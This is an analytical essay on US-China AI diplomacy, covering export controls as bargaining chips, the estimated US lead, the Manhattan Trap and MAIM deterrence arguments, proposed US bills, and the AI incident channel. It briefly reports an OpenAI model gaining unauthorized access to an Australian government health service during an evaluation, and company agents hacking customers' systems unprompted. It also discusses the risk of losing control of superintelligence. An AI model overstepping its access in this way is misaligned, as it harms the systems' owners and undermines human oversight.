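Chip export controls make an AI agreement harder to verify, but they may also be the best thing Washington has to trade for one. The Safeguard case suggested that a bargaining chip works only if its owner is willing to trade it and can give it up separately, and if the rival wants it gone, can't get around it cheaply, and can check the limit. Few AI assets meet all five conditions, and private companies own several of these assets, so a government can't simply hand them over.

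### How far ahead is the United States?

The value of any concession depends on the size of the American lead, and published estimates differ widely. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

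But Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI report, described the gap as largely closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the smallest on record.

A lead of several months in AI can amount to a difference of only a few percent in score. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by eight points since January 2026. Eight points represents four months of progress, but only about 5 percent of the score of a leading model from late 2025.

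Measurements differ even on whether the American lead over China is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that an American government testing center had found a widening gap, while an independent index showed a steady one. A Chinese negotiator who trusts the 3 percent figure and an American who trusts the government's chart would each expect to do well without a deal, just as Russia and Japan each expected to in 1904.

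The gap in computing power is probably larger, though good recent figures are scarce. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that American sites had about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and Chinese sites about 15 percent. Their list covered at most a fifth of the world's total. The Stanford report put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

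### What each side could put on the table

| Asset | Would the owner trade it? | Does the rival want it gone? | Is there a cheap way around it? | Can the owner give it up separately? | Can the rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | No, Trump has promised to keep it | Yes | Partly, through copying and better algorithms | No, companies sell these models | Hardly |
| Planned American data centers | The companies probably wouldn't | Probably | Not while China is short of chips | Yes, before construction | Yes, if they are large |
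| American chip export controls | In part | Yes | Only smuggling and cloud rental | Yes | Yes |
| American bans on access to models | The companies decide | Somewhat | Yes, Chinese models | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese rare earth controls | Yes, at least for a time | Yes | Not for years | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight releases | Unclear | Americans disagree | Hardly | Only future releases | Yes |
| Chinese data centers and chip factories | Very unlikely | Yes | Only by building more | Hardly | Large sites only |

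Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven of them, and in October it announced much broader rules. After Trump and Xi met on October 30, each government suspended a restriction for a year. China suspended the broader rules, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So the two governments can trade technology controls when the controls are hurting both countries. But these concessions only eased restrictions on commerce temporarily, and neither government accepted a limit on what it could develop.

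Open-weight releases would be easy to monitor, since everyone can see when a company publishes a model. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so China could offer only to withhold future ones. Beijing also benefits from these releases, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats openness as a national strategy that strengthens Chinese industry. Some Americans fear what criminals could do with the models, while others like having them cheaply.

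Access to American models is mostly for companies to offer. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, described the company's ban on majority Chinese-owned customers anywhere in the world. Access would help Chinese developers chiefly with distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought distillation explained only part of those companies' progress. An American government that believes the accusation won't want to offer more access.

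Planned data centers closely resemble Safeguard physically. They are large and fixed, satellites can count them, and a country loses little by giving one up before construction starts. But no president could stop Stargate by cutting federal funding, the way Nixon could have stopped Safeguard.

### Export controls and Safeguard

Chip controls are the closest match to Safeguard. China wants them lifted and needs years to replace the restricted chips. A president can loosen the rules gradually, and Chinese buyers would know at once whether the chips had arrived. American officials are also ambivalent about the controls, as Nixon's were about Safeguard by 1971. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between using the controls as a bargaining tool and enforcing them firmly, and expects a policy in between.

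The United States has already traded some of this leverage for money. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. China might have made concessions of its own in return for the same access.

The controls also fail to stop some chips from reaching China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang claimed not to have known about the diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Every chip that gets through reduces what China would give up to end the controls, and the anger in Congress makes it politically harder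 for a president to relax them.

If the United States gave up its chip controls in return for a cap on training, China would get the chips it needed to break the cap, whereas the Soviet Union got no new weapons when the United States gave up most of Safeguard. China could sign the agreement, stockpile chips for two years, and then withdraw.

Washington could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in stages, for example a fixed number after every six months of verified compliance. Legal sales might also help inspectors, who could trace those chips more easily than smuggled or Chinese-made ones.

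### The case for keeping the lead

Many Americans think Washington should trade neither the controls nor the lead they protect. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they hold a "substantial lead in compute", and that their main task is to avoid wasting it. Chhabra called access to advanced chips the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Supporters of this view also argue that a lead gives a country time to be careful, since one that is seven months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be in front.

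Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development, keep chip export controls, and coordinate with China at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but favors legal limits on its speed. In the first essay, published in September, he asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips to China. Beijing called that plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

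This resembles Reagan's position at Reykjavik, where he wanted deep missile cuts but also wanted to keep SDI. Gorbachev eventually signed a treaty on those terms, so Amodei's combination isn't hopeless. China might accept some safety measures for its own protection, but it seems much less likely to accept a cap on its best models while the controls stay in place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries.

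The lead in AI is the asset most like SDI. The country that holds it values it largely for what it may become, the rival can't measure it, and a president has publicly promised to keep it. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Unlike SDI, which never worked, frontier models are already in use and earning money, which makes them even harder to trade away.

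### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. There are two of these assumptions:

- ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
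- Governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what ASI could do.

Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. They grant both for the sake of argument and find three dangers.

The first danger is war. If ASI would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid an attack only if China failed to understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race to ASI. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments understand ASI, the second is implausible for such a large project, and the third means the United States might lose.

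The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would give that country a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is when it would be hardest to control.

Even a controllable ASI could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over Congress and the courts as over China.

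Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. (Their printed table seems to list the mixed outcomes in reverse order. To fit their description, a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0.)

With these numbers, a side does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other is holding back is above $1/9$, or about 11 percent. If $p$ is its estimate of that chance, holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

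The result depends heavily on the payoffs, though.

| Payoffs | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| The original example | 11 percent |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50 percent |
| Holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0 | 86 percent |
| Racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No level is enough |

The case with −50 matters most because Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state. On that premise, a government would need a lot of verification before it held back. They could reply that a lone racer would probably lose control of its ASI, leaving the country that held back no worse off than if it had raced too. That may be right, but it would persuade a government to hold back only if its leaders believed it.

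In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of ASI if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They build it, even though they know it could kill everyone. An agreement with inspections that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

Inspectors might also be unable to tell an ASI project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they expect an ASI project to stand out because of its enormous data centers. By late 2026, ordinary commercial AI also used enormous data centers. Hashim and colleagues quote a statement in which OpenAI's leaders wrote "As we approach superintelligence", and the company is approaching it through its regular line of products. The renaming order blurs the distinction further,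 since a foreign reader can't tell whether a promise to lead in "super intelligence" refers to ASI or to ordinary AI such as customer service software.

Fearon doubts the military assumption. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike or build a perfect defense against retaliation, because defenders have decoys and other ways to deliver weapons, and nobody could test such a plan realistically. If he is right, countries have much less reason to race for ASI, and their rivals have much less reason to start a war over it. Governments would still compete for wealth and ordinary military strength. Katzke and Futerman say little about that competition, because they accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to ASI.

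### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share this fear of ASI but think that threats might restrain the race without a treaty. They argue that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance, because they would be in danger whether that country succeeded or lost control of its AI, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter countries from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the situation between the AI powers.

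If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that no country could use a lead in AI to reach a monopoly, the American lead is easier to trade away than it looks. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime they describe, would also need some of what a treaty needs. They recommend clear communication about how a conflict might escalate, data centers located away from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what those centers are doing.

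One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that everyone would recognize a nuclear attack, while the AI progress that MAIM would have to prevent is gradual and mostly looks like ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues include defining the thresholds among the hard problems that have no purely technical solution. Deterrence has already failed if Washington thinks it is training a better office assistant and Beijing thinks it sees a bid for world domination.

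Mueller's paper, in the same collection as Fearon's, raises two more difficulties. Covert sabotage is hard to trace, so the victim may not know whom to blame or may blame the wrong country. Governments can also harden or hide their facilities so that an attack is less likely to succeed, which would also make those governments harder to deter and inspect. MAIM could also cause the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, because the target may see what the attacker considers limited sabotage as an act of war.

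### Can a government deliver restraint?

A president who signed a limit on frontier AI would be promising that private companies will comply. These companies have committed huge sums to data centers, expecting better models to pay for them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares the $100 billion to $500 billion that Stargate's investors promised with about $30 billion, in today's money, for the Manhattan Project. Safeguard's contractors lost a customer when the program ended. Under a cap, AI companies would lose future products and still owe money for their data centers, so they would probably fight it in Congress and the courts.

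Some AI companies might not fight a cap. Each spends so much on its next model partly because its competitors do, so a cap on all of them would let everyone spend less. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with American limits and extending them abroad later. It argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal.

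Companies may support weaker measures in private than in public. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more, including speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

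The US government has already shown that it can stop a model. It caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). That was a short interruption of service, whereas a treaty would require limits on training that last for years and survive a change of president.

Several proposals in Congress would create that kind of power, though none was law as of early December 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that would also have overridden state AI laws. The three main bills in December would leave stronger state laws alone. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

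- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. Three members of each party introduced the original version in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, its lead Republican, had not formally joined the revised bill.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
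- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would give a president much to offer in a negotiation. It would allow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include computing power, which most treaty proposals cap. With that law in place, a president could tell China that American companies would keep to a cap as long as Chinese companies did. The evaluators could also produce records for foreign inspectors to check.

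But the law might come too late. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the average American lead. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as one for "serious and immediate danger", so it could hardly serve as a routine way to carry out a treaty.

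The Chinese Communist Party can order a company to stop without waiting for a law, but foreigners have little way of knowing whether it gave the order or whether the company obeyed. China also has more companies to watch. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. An American law would take longer, but it might be worth more in a negotiation than a Chinese order because China could read it and see companies being sued under it.

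Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets, incentives that a simple cap would not offer. But the cartel would work best where a few companies dominate, which is truer of the United States than of China, and it would do more to restrict military uses than to slow the race for better models.

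### The price of promising to win

A president who has promised to win suffers politically for accepting any limit. That penalty raises $V$, the program's value to its owner, in the inequality $V < r \times \min(H, C)$ from the Safeguard case. The promise may also raise $H$, the harm the rival expects, but a higher $H$ adds leverage only until it reaches $C$, the cost of the rival's cheapest countermeasure.

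Suppose $V$ is 20, $H$ is 40, $C$ is 50, and the rival's confidence in the deal, $r$, is 0.8. The rival will offer up to 32, which is more than $V$, so a deal is possible. Now suppose the president promises a permanent lead. $H$ rises to 70, but a countermeasure still costs 50, so the rival's best offer rises only to 40. If the political penalty has raised $V$ to 35, the gap between the best offer and $V$ shrinks from 12 to 5. If the promise also makes the rival doubt that the president would keep to any limit, so that $r$ falls to 0.6, the best offer is 30, which is less than $V$, and there is no deal.

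China's ability to narrow the gap with fewer chips suggests that its $C$ may be fairly low. If so, boasting about the lead mostly makes it harder for an American president to settle.

The United States could keep a trade possible by not promising a permanent lead when it announces its program. It could say that it will build whatever it needs to avoid falling behind, and will keep training runs below a stated size as long as China does the same and lets inspectors check. A president could then accept a limit without breaking a promise. AI Frontiers suggests something similar for ASI, namely a strong stand against any attempt to develop it "at home and abroad".

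Stating the terms early has a drawback: the rival may wait for Congress to give up the program for nothing. Katzke and Futerman also consider public pledges a weak form of commitment when a state's survival is at stake, so the offer would need to be backed by inspections. But stating the terms early worked for Reagan with the Pershing II.

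## Dialogue, warning and restraint: what the United States and China have agreed

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a cap on AI development with stated terms. What the two governments have agreed so far costs them much less. It helps to sort agreements between rivals into four grades, by how much each side gives up:

- **Talking:** the two sides exchange views and promise nothing else.
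- **Warning:** each side promises to tell the other about certain incidents.
- **Limiting use:** each side promises not to do certain things with the technology, but can build whatever it likes.
- **Limiting development:** each side accepts limits on what it builds.

Limits on use can exist for decades without limits on development. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not their production. Treaties banning production followed only in 1972 for germ weapons and 1993 for gas.

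### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line, a teletype link that printed written messages, gave the leaders a quick way to reach each other but didn't oblige either to use it.

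The US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents of September 30, 1971 went further by specifying when each side had to send a message. Both promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. Each side had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other country.

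The treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water followed the hotline agreement by less than seven weeks, but that is weak evidence that the hotline led to limits. The two governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both agreements more attractive. Kosygin's behavior in 1967 is better evidence of the hotline's effect. On June 5 he used it to contact Johnson about the war that had just broken out between Israel and its neighbors, but less than three weeks later, at Glassboro, he still wouldn't bargain over missile defenses.

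The accidents agreement was a warning agreement, but it came out of the same arms limitation talks as the ABM Treaty, which followed eight months later. The SALT delegations had set up a separate group to work on the warning agreement while they were still arguing about missiles and defenses.

Warning arrangements could also improve while talks on limits were stalled. In July 1984, while the Soviet delegation was still absent from the arms talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax equipment to the hotline. In September 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and three months later the INF Treaty made these centers the channel for the notices it required. This is probably the most that a Cold War warning agreement did for limits. It helped the two sides carry out the treaty, but Gorbachev had decided to seek the treaty months earlier.

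### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese steps on AI have not climbed the four grades in order.

| Date | Step | Grade | Do the two governments' accounts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI | Talking | Each published its own summary |
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Limiting use | Yes |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Talking | Yes, apart from its name |
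| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Warning | Yes |
| November 2026 | Plan to compare ways of testing models | Talking | Only the American side has described it |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Limiting use | Only the American side has described it |

In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their summaries of the meeting. It was a modest commitment, since American policy already required a human to make that decision and neither side proposed a way to check compliance. China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the Lima statement did not restart them.

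Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, found "uncertain promise" in the summit's new consultation channels. By July 24, a Chinese spokesperson had offered to help carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

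Officials then held an AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called it the first under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and add the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries, which differ mainly in that Washington calls the talks an "SI Dialogue" and Beijing calls them an "AI Dialogue". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

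The United States and China disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Kratsios had already ruled out any move toward global governance. For now, China gives up little by taking Wang's position, because nobody has drafted rules that would bind it.

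On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either side to test anything, but it could be useful later. If the two governments measured models in the same way, they would have less room to disagree about who was ahead, and a treaty could refer to the common test.

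It isn't clear whether the governments have held a session of the dialogue since September. The next exchange was due in November, but by November 17 they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised exchange.

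### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It is the meeting's most substantial result and the hardest to confirm. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout, reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version at the meeting, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a specific commitment.

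Bessent also described the commitment in two ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne quotes. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones picked its own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but not the first. The difference matters because both armed forces want such weapons.

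Either version would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but both governments published the Lima commitment. An outsider also can't see whether an officer approved a strike or the software chose it, and Bessent mentioned no way to check.

Trump described the results more loosely. According to Reuters, he said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he had spoken to NBC of minimum guardrails and acknowledged that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, the guardrails could belong to any of the four grades.

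### What the incident channel leaves open

The 1971 agreement listed the events that each side had to report, but the AI channel has no public list of this kind. EconoTimes notes that the governments also have not said who would staff the channel or what a side should do when it receives an alert. According to Stan, the American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security, but this does not settle most of the hard cases.

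One of these cases has already occurred. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. China wasn't the victim, and the damage was apparently small. A warning threshold low enough to cover this incident would also give Beijing a running account of how American models fail, while a high threshold would keep those failures secret but might leave the channel unused until a disaster.

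Governments may also be slow to learn of an AI incident. In 1971 each country's armed forces held its nuclear weapons, so reports of an incident went up the chain of command. But private companies run the American AI models and would usually notice a problem first. A June 2026 order asks developers to submit their most capable models for government review before release, but this is voluntary, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

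A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that it was an accident and a 70 percent chance that it was a deliberate attack. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. It would send that message after 90 percent of real accidents, but also after 60 percent of attacks, in the hope of avoiding retaliation. If $a$ is the initial chance of an accident, $w$ the chance of a message after an accident and $f$ the chance of the same message after an attack, the new estimate is

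$$\frac{a w}{a w + (1-a) f} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 39\ \text{percent}.$$

The message alone barely helps, but if Washington had to include computer logs that it could forge convincingly after only 5 percent of attacks, the estimate would rise to about 89 percent. The logs might show how the agent works and which systems it can break into, though, so American officials would hesitate to share them in an emergency. They could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on what evidence to send. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

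A call during a crisis helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

### The steps beside the announcements

| Period | Announcements and rivalry | US-China steps on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An advisory commission to Congress proposes a Manhattan Project for AI | The Lima statement, three days earlier |
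| 2025 | Stargate, the American AI Action Plan, the Genesis Mission | No new agreement on AI |
| May to July 2026 | A June order on American AI leadership | Leaders discuss AI in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Trump promises the UN to keep the American lead | First talks under the trade mechanism, then the regular dialogue and the incident channel |
| Late September and October 2026 | The renaming order and the Super Intelligence Force | Wang calls for common rules |
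| November 2026 | Washington tightens chip controls three days before the summit | Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting |

Superiority announcements did not end contact between the United States and China. The two countries held talks in September, and Xi received Trump warmly in November despite the new chip controls.

The United States and China reached no agreements on AI in 2025, a year in which the United States made three large announcements. The timing is not clear evidence that superiority programs undermine restraint, because a tariff war and a new American president also affected relations that year. The Geneva talks had not led to a second round even before Biden left office.

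The sequence doesn't establish whether announcements prevent limits on AI development, which neither government has accepted. At Reykjavik, Reagan refused a Soviet offer that would have limited missile defense. Nobody has publicly made a comparable offer on AI. Trump's promise of a lead may have discouraged Chinese officials from proposing a limit. Those officials may not want one themselves, or both governments may think that nobody could verify it.

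Trump's own statements are the closest thing to direct evidence. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Five days later, he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones. KSL quoted him as saying, "We're leading now over China and everyone else ..."

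This fits the foreclosure argument but, as with Reagan at Reykjavik, the promise may not have caused the refusal. Trump would presumably value the lead just as much even if he had never mentioned it at the UN.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Xi called for the development of AI to be "always under human control". Wang has asked for common rules. These statements are friendlier to regulation than anything Trump has said, but any government can claim to keep AI under human control while building models as large as it likes. Neither government has asked for limits on development, so on that question they may be closer than their speeches suggest.

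Trump's language had softened a little by November, when he called guardrails good. But at Shenzhen he still warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Why talk at all?

Trade explains much of the diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side, and the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the agreement to improve communication about AI alongside a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and a trade truce that lasts until January 10, 2027. George Chen, a consultant cited in the article, suggests that both sides may want to start with something easy, such as farm goods, because AI and chip controls are more contentious.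 An incident channel with no rules is also easy, and it would give both leaders an achievement to announce without touching the chip dispute.

Fear of accidents explains better than a wish to improve trade relations why the two governments chose a channel for AI incidents in particular. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to. Such an agent can also break into a Chinese network, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. In a September poll cited by KSL, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

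Fear can't be the whole explanation either. China was already speaking of a consensus on AI in July, before the alarm in September, and Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax. Bessent and the Chinese negotiators may have taken the danger more seriously than Trump did. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

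The most important factor may be how little talking requires of either side. A dialogue doesn't slow AI training, and either side can leave it. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead. If this factor is what matters, we should see many agreements to talk, fewer to warn or to limit use, and none to limit development, which is roughly what has happened. But the foreclosure argument predicts the same pattern, since a promise to win makes only the agreements that require more of each side harder to sign, so the pattern can't tell us which explanation is right.

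Trade and fear of accidents are easier to tell apart as motives for the AI talks. If the talks are mainly a courtesy between trading partners, they should stop when the two countries fall out over trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires a few weeks later. If it lapses and officials keep working on the incident channel, fear of accidents will look like the stronger motive.
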